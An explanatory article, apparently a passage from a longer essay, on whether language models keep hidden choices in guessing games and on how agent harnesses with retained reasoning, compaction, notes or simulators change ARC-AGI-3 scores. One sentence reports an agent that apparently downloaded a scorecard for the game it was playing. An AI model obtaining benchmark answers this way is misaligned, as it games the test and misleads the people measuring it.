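A model that has picked the library over the cleaner as its second stop has to keep that choice somewhere. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a similar case, the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role will say it has thought of an object and start answering. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it hasn't committed to any object and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, with each answer leaving fewer objects that still fit.

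Their test uses the button in many chat programs that regenerates the last reply. Suppose the player gives up and the model reveals that it was thinking of a teapot. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a flowerpot, which also fits all its earlier answers. A model that had chosen the teapot at the start would name it every time. Shanahan and colleagues add that the problem is easy to fix by having the model record an object, either in a monologue hidden from the user or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

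### Ten options and no choice

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested whether two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, could keep a choice they had not written down. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A program then asked which one it had chosen. The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so the activations were the same too, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. If all the runs had shared one choice, the answers should have agreed, but they were spread over the ten options.

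The models kept a choice reliably once it was in the text. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also sampled an option and added it to the conversation, and the models' later answers followed that option in about 99% of branches.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model's secret target seemed to shift from turn to turn. Shkolnikov later found similar shifts when the text contained no choice and almost none when it did, which suggests that the models in the earlier study never had a target.

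In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a conversation in which the model had supposedly thought of a number from one to ten. Without ever asking the model to name the number, they asked whether it was one, then returned to the same point in the conversation and asked whether it was two, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to one. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they nearly always answered "no".

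A few models had totals close to one, but at least one of them probably got there by luck. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. Models trained to reason before answering did no better. They had little chance to, because the researchers had written the reply "I've thought of an integer" themselves, so the models could not pick a number in their private reasoning.

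The same researchers also played a long version of twenty questions, with up to 250 questions about size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. But it still did so in 158 games when every question named the object it was supposed to have in mind, so a missing choice can't explain most of these contradictions.

### A proof about Hangman

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that ordinary chatbots can't properly play games like Hangman. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the places where each one occurs.

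The proof concerns a *public-only chat agent*, whose reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's latest message, $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible reply, so the agent may choose at random. A reasoning model counts as public-only if the program deletes its private reasoning after every turn.

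In what Baldelli and colleagues call a *private state interactive task*, the agent must pick a secret *s* from a set *D* and then give the reply that the rules require for that secret, $\mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. Their theorem says that no public-only agent can guarantee both of these properties:

- *Hidden-state consistency*: for some fixed secret, every reply is the one the rules require.
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules single out the secret, the conversation leaves at least one other candidate possible.

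Suppose the only possible words are "cat" and "cot". The board shows "c _ t", and the player guesses "a". Let *p* be the probability that the agent says yes.

| Secret word | Reply the rules require | Probability that the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Yes, in second place | *p* |
| cot | No | 1 − *p* |

A consistent host would need both probabilities to be 1, but they always add up to 1. The agent can't adjust *p* to suit the secret, because the conversation is the same in both rows. Replying at random doesn't help either, because with *p* = 0.5 the agent gives the wrong reply half the time, whichever word is the secret. Announcing the word at the start would solve the problem but give away the secret.

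### A host who always picks "cat"

The proof assumes that the same conversation could occur with either word as the agent's secret. But an agent could instead work out "cat" from the opening message at every turn, always saying yes to "a" and always naming "cat" at the end. Its replies fit one fixed secret, and "cot" remains possible under the rules until the player guesses a vowel. This agent meets both definitions without storing anything, so the theorem is too strong as worded. The proof needs replies that would fit *either* secret, but the definition of consistency only requires them to fit *some* secret.

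Baldelli and colleagues come close to conceding this in an appendix, where they note that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always lead to the same secret. A host who always plays "cat" arguably isn't choosing a word, and regular players would soon catch on. An agent could avoid both problems by deriving the word from details of the opening message, such as the player's name. The word would then vary from game to game, and the agent could still work it out again at every turn.

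Trained models don't necessarily behave like this, even with greedy decoding. The blog post *There is no one there* describes an experiment devised by Gunnar Zarncke, in which a Mistral model wrote that it had secretly chosen a number from 1 to 100. The program always took the most likely token, so the conversation was identical up to the first question. The model's answer to one question implied that its number was above 50, but its answer to a different question, asked at the same point instead, implied that it was 50 or below. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in the same way. Each question added new text, and the model apparently inferred a different number after each one.

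One reader of the post pointed out that the model may have failed to pick a number or to keep it. Sampling is a model's normal source of randomness, so a model that can't write the number down may have no way to make a random pick. It might also represent a number only in a late layer, which would leave later positions few layers to use it.

The proof does exclude a choice that can differ between two games with the same public conversation. Sampling produces this kind of choice, and the drawn token is its only trace in the network. If two games have the same words up to "I've thought of one", they have the same activations and the same KV cache, so the network can't hold a different secret in each. The conclusion of Baldelli and colleagues therefore holds for choices made by sampling.

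A player might not notice that the agent hadn't chosen a word. The agent could pick its answer to the guess "a" at random, say no, and name "cot" at the end. Every answer in the finished game would be consistent with "cot". To show that the agent hadn't settled on "cot" earlier, someone has to go back and play the game a different way.

### Forking the game

Baldelli and colleagues did this by copying a game after four turns and continuing each copy differently. In one copy, the player asked the host to reveal the word. In the others, the player asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the board, including the one just revealed. If the host reveals "cat" and the other candidates include "cot" and "cut", the possible outcomes look like this:

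| Outcome | "Is it cat?" | "Is it cot?" | "Is it cut?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Yes | No | No |
| Over-confirmation | Yes | Yes | No |
| State substitution | No | Yes | No |
| All denial | No | No | No |

In a fifth outcome, leakage, the host has already given the word away before the copying. Only the first outcome counts as a success.

The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, and Qwen3, with 50 games for every combination of model and method. Besides the plain models, they tried four memory systems that save notes on a conversation and retrieve the relevant ones. They also tried an agent that kept all its private reasoning from earlier turns, and a design of their own with a private working memory, a short block of text that the user doesn't see. These are the percentages of self-consistent games in Hangman:

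| Method | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Mem0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| A-Mem | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| LightMem | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| All private reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Working memory, model decides when to update | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Working memory, updated after every reply | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

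The four memory systems failed because they never saved the secret word. In one game, Mem0's notes recorded that the user wanted to guess "h", "b" and "i" and that the game allowed six lives. By contrast, the working memory from another game listed the secret word, "puzzle", along with the lives left and the letters guessed.

In the most successful version, a second call to the model rewrote the working memory after every reply. This call could read the private reasoning from that turn before the program discarded it. Letting the model decide when to save something was less reliable, especially with Qwen3 32B. The working memory usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the agent needed when it kept all its reasoning.

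The number of turns before the copying made little difference. When the researchers also tried two, six and eight turns with GPT-OSS 120B, the plain model scored between 8% and 18%, and the best working memory scored between 96% and 98%. The score covers only the answers after the copying, so a host that had wrongly denied a letter earlier could still pass.

The second task was a training exercise for medical students. The model chose a medical condition and answered questions about symptoms, and the results were less tidy:

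| Method | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Best of the four memory systems | 4 | 50 | 20 | 28 |
| All private reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Working memory, updated after every reply | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

Qwen3 32B did badly with every method, largely because it tended to reveal the secret condition.

GPT-OSS 120B's result with Mem0 is harder to explain. The model was self-consistent in half of its games, nearly as often as when it kept all its reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues say that the four memory systems did no better than the plain models, which is true of Hangman but not of this result. One possible explanation for the consistency is that the model strongly favoured sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, when asked to reveal the condition. A model that arrives at sarcoidosis every time it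 considers the symptoms will often confirm it and reject the other conditions, just as the host who always picks "cat" would confirm that word and reject others.

Preferring one answer doesn't guarantee consistency, though. In Hangman, the same model preferred the word "planet" even more strongly, but without a working memory it usually failed by confirming several candidates as the secret word.

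### Choices inside a plan

Suppose a user describes the three errands and the model replies only that it has worked out a route, without writing down whether the cleaner or the library comes second. If the user asks whether she'll need cash at the second stop, the model may say yes, which implies the cleaner is second. If she asks instead whether to have her book ready there, it may also say yes, which implies the library is second.

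This does little harm in a single conversation, because the first answer becomes part of the text and later answers can follow it. The risk is greater when a harness starts two copies of the model from the same conversation, for example one to write directions and one to set reminders. The copies may choose different routes, since neither has access to the other's choice. A few words in the shared text, such as "library second", would prevent this.

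The reason for a choice can disappear in the same way. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the models explained options picked by sampling as readily as if they had chosen them for a reason. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, they gave that reason. So if a model didn't write down a reason when it made a choice, its later explanation may be new.

Many current models write their choices down in reasoning that the user doesn't see, and the choice lasts only as long as the program keeps that reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues, citing developers' documentation from 2025, report that standard chat interfaces discarded this reasoning after every turn. They tried Hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 25 November 2025, and all three played without a stored word. Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed it choosing "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked about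 the letter A, the summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

Newer models have replaced the ones in that trial, and developers can let reasoning carry over between turns, as in some runs on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. A user can check a product by playing several games of twenty questions and regenerating the final reveal a few times in each. If the object changes within a game, the product didn't keep a choice. If it stays the same within each game but differs between games that began with the same words, the product probably stored the choice. If every game ends with the same object, the model may just tend to pick that object.

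## What is gained by carrying reasoning from one step to the next?

An agent on a long task has much more to keep than a secret word, which fits in one line of notes. It works out things along the way, such as what an action does and which attempts have failed. If the harness deletes that reasoning after each step, the model has to infer it again from the remaining text, as Ben does at each door. In 2026, several groups measured how much this reduces performance, most of them with the same set of games.

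### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In each of its turn-based games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. In the third level, a mirror line becomes movable. No single picture of the board shows how the pieces move, so the player has to discover the rule by comparing pictures and then remember it.

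The score depends on how many actions the player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed a level as the human baseline. The score for a game is

$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_l w_l\, c_l}{\sum_l w_l},\; \frac{\sum_{l\ \text{completed}} w_l}{\sum_l w_l}\right)$$

Here $c_l$ is the credit for level *l*. It is 1 for matching the baseline, up to 1.15 for beating it, less than 1 for taking more actions, and 0 for an unfinished level. The weights $w_l$ rise with each level. In a game with six levels they run from 1 to 6, so an agent that completes only the first two can score at most 3/21, or 14.3%.

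People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. Language models did far worse at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In the replays, a common failure was that a model understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

### What the official harness deleted

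GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had finished a Pokémon game in another harness, scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's trouble to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and the brief notes beside them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

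In July 2026, OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products, one that kept the private reasoning in the conversation and one that used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

OpenAI reports that the model thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. So deleting the reasoning had made the model spend time repeating inferences, and the repeated inferences had been less useful than the originals. But the post doesn't give a separate score for each change, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much came from compaction. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since both settings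 are part of the programming interface it recommends in the post.

The retained reasoning is text, although users can't read it, so the gain doesn't depend on a plan surviving in activations alone.

### Astra with its own notes and with its own reasoning

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal one that works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games, with the cost of each run:

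| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the Adapter column mean little. The Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster overall. They used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses.

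The Standard harness also lets the model carry information forward. Its instructions are to repeat anything needed later in the visible reply, and it keeps those replies until the history grows too long. Astra used this well. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, which is a persistent plan like the one on Anna's card. In another it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Astra's score of 62.7% was therefore achieved with notes it had chosen itself. The gap reflects what those notes left out, as well as the difference between summarising old turns and dropping them.

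The gap between the Standard and Adapter scores is widest at low effort. When the harness deletes the reasoning after each action, the model has to redo it in the next turn, and at low effort it may not think for long enough. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model can build on it over many turns, even when it thinks only briefly in each. This would explain why the Standard score falls steadily from the max row to the low row while the Adapter score barely changes.

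Retaining private reasoning doesn't explain the last row. With effort set to none, the model presumably has no private reasoning to retain, yet the Adapter was still 61.5 points ahead. Compaction is the most likely reason. The model may also have put its thinking into its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. That could be why it scored higher under that harness with no private reasoning than with a little.

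ARC Prize reports both scores because it considers them measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

ARC Prize already had a reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of any particular game. The Adapter score is also closer to what a user of the company's products would get, while the Standard score also tests whether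 the model can decide what to write down.

Chen and colleagues consider how to divide credit between model and harness one of the field's most important open measurement problems. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer help much with the strongest models, because their scores are close to the maximum. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and four other models above 97%, though Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 2.82%. Companies may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5. Such training could raise a model's scores on both harnesses, but it wouldn't by itself explain a gap of 36 points or more between those scores.

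### Taking the gain apart

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, ran the separate tests that OpenAI's post lacks, though with a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He changed the harness in steps and tested the model on four public games. He chose these games partly because the published gap between the two harnesses was large.

| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
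|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, asks for notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, asks for notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, doesn't ask for notes | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Adapter: summarises, keeps reasoning, doesn't ask for notes | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 54 points of the 63-point gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter, without any retained reasoning. Half of that gain disappeared when the prompts for notes were removed, but adding retained reasoning more than made up the loss. Notes and retained reasoning may partly substitute for each other, since either can preserve what a summary misses. Lencevicius didn't test a harness that had both.

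Each cell reports one counted run, and scores varied widely between runs. Two runs of the Standard harness on FT09 scored 58.2 and 18.1. In the third row, the 18.1 for FT09 replaced an earlier run that had reached 71.4 before its summaries failed. If that run had counted, retained reasoning would have accounted for 35% of the gap instead of 57%. The other two games can't show how much retained reasoning contributes, because every version with a summary won SB26 and no version got past the second level of R11L.

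A second, much larger experiment by Lencevicius answers a simpler question more clearly. In each short episode, a model is shown a fact early on and needs it later to choose among ten options. In some episodes it can look the fact up again. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was right in all 200 episodes of each kind when it had the full history. When the harness had dropped the turn containing the fact, the model was still right in all 200 episodes where it could look again, but in only 15 of the 200 where it couldn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in 200 episodes when it could look again and in none when it couldn't, because it gave no answer without the fact.

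Asking Luna for notes raised its success in the hardest case only to 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of these episodes, and whenever they did, Luna used it correctly. So Luna failed mainly because it usually hadn't written the fact down before learning that it would matter.

Dropping old turns also cost more. With Luna, the shortened history used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the full one but cost about three to four times as much. Providers charge less for text whose keys and values they have already stored, and removing the oldest turns makes much of what they stored unusable. This may also have contributed to the higher cost of Astra's Standard runs.

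Han, Hu and colleagues took a third approach, adding parts to the official harness one after another. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, the score rose as follows:

| Part added | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each picture written out as numbers | 13.3 |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.3 |
| More actions and more time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8 |
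| Two files for the model's notes | 70.1 |
| A store of every past frame, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0 |

The continuous conversation and compaction together added 14 points, and the notes added 4. Access to the original frames added 24, which fits the result from the short episodes. A model that can look back at an old frame doesn't need to have noted every detail that later turns out to matter. When Han, Hu and colleagues halved the amount of text the complete system could hold before compaction, its score fell by only 0.4 points.

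A picture takes about 308 tokens and its written version about 4,000, so part of the large gain from images may come from fitting more history in the same space. In the complete system, where old frames were always available, the written version did about as well as images. The gain measured for each part also depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

### A scratchpad that helped nobody

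Khanal, Tao and Zhou reported in *Beyond pass@1* (April 2026) that memory made agents worse. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each. Half the tasks were long, meaning they would take a person at least half an hour.

Their measure, the Graceful Degradation Score, gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to one, and the score adds the weights of the subtasks that the agent completes correctly:

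$$\mathrm{GDS} = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[\text{subtask } i \text{ completed correctly}], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

One task is to repair a program that queries a database too often. An agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60.

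The plain version of the agent used the ReAct loop of thoughts and actions. The memory version added a tool for saving notes, and the harness put all the notes into the prompt at every step. These are the average scores on the long tasks:

| Model | Change with notes | Score without notes | Score with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
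| Qwen3 30B | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | −0.03 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The study counts the first six models as hurt and the last four as unaffected, but GLM-4.5 Air and DeepSeek V3 lost the same amount despite being in different groups. Four models lost 0.06 or more. The finding that no model improved is more reliable than the division into two groups.

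Khanal and colleagues blame overhead. Saving a note used one of the agent's 70 steps, and the growing list of notes took up space in every prompt, which counted toward the limit of 120,000 input tokens per episode. They didn't test this explanation by relaxing the limits. They recommend against simple scratchpads on long tasks unless developers first weigh the overhead against the benefit for the specific task.

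### Why the results differ

The systems differed in several ways at once:

| | Notes in the Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | Recent observations and replies | Observations, replies and reasoning, with a summary of older turns | The conversation so far, plus the notes |
| Who selects what to keep | The model, in every reply | Nobody until the history is too long; then the model, in a summary | The model, by calling a tool |
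| Extra work | A few words per reply | An occasional summary | One step per note, and all the notes in every prompt |
| Training with this method | None reported | Yes, in OpenAI's models | None reported |

The most important factor is probably what the harness keeps. In the scratchpad study, the conversation was already in the context, so a note mostly repeated what the model could read there. On ARC-AGI-3, the Adapter preserved material that the Standard harness deleted. The two results are compatible if memory helps when it restores lost information and hurts when it only duplicates what is in the context.

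Keeping only part of the history can, however, work better than keeping all of it. *RECAP*, a method in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), selects what to keep with a simple program instead of another call to a model. On a software benchmark, one model scored 4.1 points higher with RECAP than with the full history, and another scored 0.8 points higher, while using about half the context. But a poor selection can easily lose the one fact that matters, as the model in the short episodes shows.

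The work of maintaining a memory can cancel its benefit, even when the memory works. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), small models submitted an answer in 115 of 200 sessions with compaction, compared with 96 without it. But each compaction took a median of 161 seconds, and the gain disappeared when the sessions had a time limit. The 70-step limit may have affected the scratchpad in the same way.

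The effect of training is harder to judge. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, and with a summary when the conversation grows too long, so the Adapter gives Astra conditions similar to those in its training. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) also lists compaction as part of the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and of a coding model from Cursor. None of the ARC-AGI-3 tests compared a model that had such training with one that hadn't. The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues at Meta, whose 27-billion-parameter memory agent made another model perform worse before the agent was trained and better afterwards.

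The ARC-AGI-3 tests also can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping a plan, because the retained reasoning mixes plans with observations, guesses about the rules and records of failure. Mehta and Datta's *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which Lencevicius cites, comes closer to isolating the plan's effect. In the household game ALFWorld, removing old turns from the context cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%. Neither keeping the plan nor showing it to the agent again closed that gap.

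## Does a strong model still need an explicit world model?

Much of what an agent has to remember in ARC-AGI-3 is how the game works, such as what each action does, what blocks a piece, and what completes a level. These rules make up a world model, which the agent in WorldCoder had to write as a program. Whether a stronger language model still benefits from writing one depends on three separate questions: whether an agent needs a world model at all, whether it has to write that world model down, and whether the harness has to require it to.

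### A simulator for every game

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had Codex write a simulator for each game it played. The agent starts with empty templates for three Python files. The first is for the rules, which turn a state and an action into the next state. The second is for code that reconstructs the state from the game's opening picture and draws the picture that a given state should produce. The third is for a planner. Only real moves count against the score, so the agent can try out long sequences in the simulator before playing any of them.

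Nobody gives the agent the rules, so it has to check its simulator against experience. In replay verification, a program runs every recorded move through the simulator and compares each predicted frame $\hat{o}$ with the frame $o$ that the game showed. After *t* moves, the set of mismatches is

$$M = \{\, i < t : \hat{o}_{i+1} \neq o_{i+1} \,\}$$

and the simulator passes only if this set is empty. Suppose a piece starts in column 2 and the agent presses "right" three times. Its first simulator adds one to the column at each press:

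| Press | Predicted column | Observed column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

The third press exposes an error. The agent could fix it by adding the rule "never go past column 4" or "dark cells block movement". Both would pass the replay, but only the second will help on a level where the walls are elsewhere. The harness therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. Once the agent has a plan, another program can carry it out one move at a time and stop as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

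On the 25 public games, with one run per game at high reasoning effort, the agent scored 41.3% with GPT-5.4 and 58.1% with GPT-5.5. The results were erratic. In the game FT09, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong model of the game too early and kept refining it instead of considering another.

### Taking the agent apart

That design combined several ideas, so its scores couldn't show which of them mattered. In July 2026, Rodionov compared four simpler versions, each of which added something to the one before:

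| Version | What the agent has to keep |
|---|---|
| Text | A written description of the game |
| Executable | The description, plus a simulator and planner in any form |
| Simplified | The same, with regular prompts to simplify them |
| Verified | The same in a fixed format, with programs for replay verification |

In the verified version, the simulator has to reproduce all 64 by 64 cells of the final frame after each recorded move. The harness tells the agent to run the check after every change but doesn't force it to. These are the scores in percent, with the cost in brackets. The cost is in millions of tokens, weighted by price so that an output token counts as one:

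| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

The verified version scored highest in every row, though by as little as 0.6 points over the next best, and it used about two to three times as many tokens as the text version. Requiring a simulator without supplying any checks helped little, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both effort levels. Model and effort level affected the score more than the version did. The average score across the four versions rose from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row.

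Each number comes from a single run through the 25 games. One game going from 0% to 100% moves the average by 4 points, more than several of the gaps in the table. On the game R11L, with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verified version scored 4.8% and the text version scored 90.6%. Matching the text version's score on that game would have raised the verified version's average by 3.4 points.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the verified version received a fixed format, templates and ready-made tools along with the checks. In all four versions, including the text one, the agent could write and run Python, so it could write a short search program for one level and reuse it later in the same conversation. The study therefore tests whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a simulator, but doesn't show how it would do without code.

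### GPT-5.6 Sol with a written description

Rodionov then ran the text and verified versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a slightly improved harness:

| Version and effort | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Moves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.34% | 178 | Not given | 32 |
| Verified, extra high | 98.97% | 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, max | 95.97% | 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verified, max | 98.77% | 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

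At max effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The verified version scored 2.8 points more but used over three times as many tokens. Its lead may be partly due to chance, because a nearly identical text version averaged 97.85% at max effort in two new runs through the games that autumn (Rodionov, 2026, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*). The lead at extra high effort looks more reliable, because three new runs of the text version averaged 92.24%, almost the same as before.

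These games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models' training data may have included them. Rodionov hid the games' names and cut off general internet access after an agent in an earlier harness had apparently downloaded a scorecard for the game it was playing. A model could still recognise a game from its pictures, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well it would play unfamiliar games.

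### Programs with and without checks

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, found a larger benefit from programs. Their harness also has the agent write a simulator, test it by replay, search in it, and compare its predictions with the game during play. They removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves:

| Version | Score |
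|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay verification | 62.3% |
| No search inside the simulator | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a simulator | 58.8% |
| No check during play | 52.4% |

Using prose lowered the score by 14 points, and using a simulator without checking it during play lowered it further. This agrees with Rodionov's result that an unchecked simulator can be less useful than notes. In one level of the game LS20, the agent with the unchecked simulator assumed it could use a refuelling station twice. It continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

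An accurate simulator still needs a search. On another level of LS20, the version without search had a simulator that matched all 252 recorded moves, but the model worked out the route itself and took 233 moves, compared with 65 for the complete system. With only ten games, one game can change an average by up to 10 points, so the order of the lower four rows is less certain than the complete system's lead.

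How much Schema appears to help depends on the comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, Schema scored 96.7% on the public games, while the same model in ordinary Codex scored 62.3%. But in Rodionov's autumn study, a Codex agent that didn't have to keep a world model scored 89.6% with the same model and effort. Most of Schema's lead over ordinary Codex probably comes from differences other than the requirement to keep a world model.

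Programs may be more useful on longer tasks. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with gems to collect. After 20,673 moves, GPT-6 Astra had found 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex. Its program had about 2,000 lines, while a version that used prose had about 6,100 lines of notes. In one room, the model learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 moves later, after at least 20 compactions, it applied the rule in a new ice maze and followed a 38-move route without a wrong prediction.

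### Finding rules the agent has never triggered

As in WorldCoder, a replay check can't reveal a rule that no recorded move has triggered. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, address this by keeping three kinds of record for each game. Notes in ordinary language hold guesses and open questions, and a Python model makes exact predictions for planning. A table of counts shows what each action has done to each type of object, and under what conditions. A program uses the counts to decide what the agent should try next:

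$$\text{priority} = 1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of trials}}$$

If the agent has never pressed a switch, pressing one has a priority of 1. If it has pressed a switch four times and a door opened every time, the priority falls to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If the door opened only twice in four presses, the priority is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Because the games have no randomness, mixed results mean the records are missing some distinction, such as the colour of the switch.

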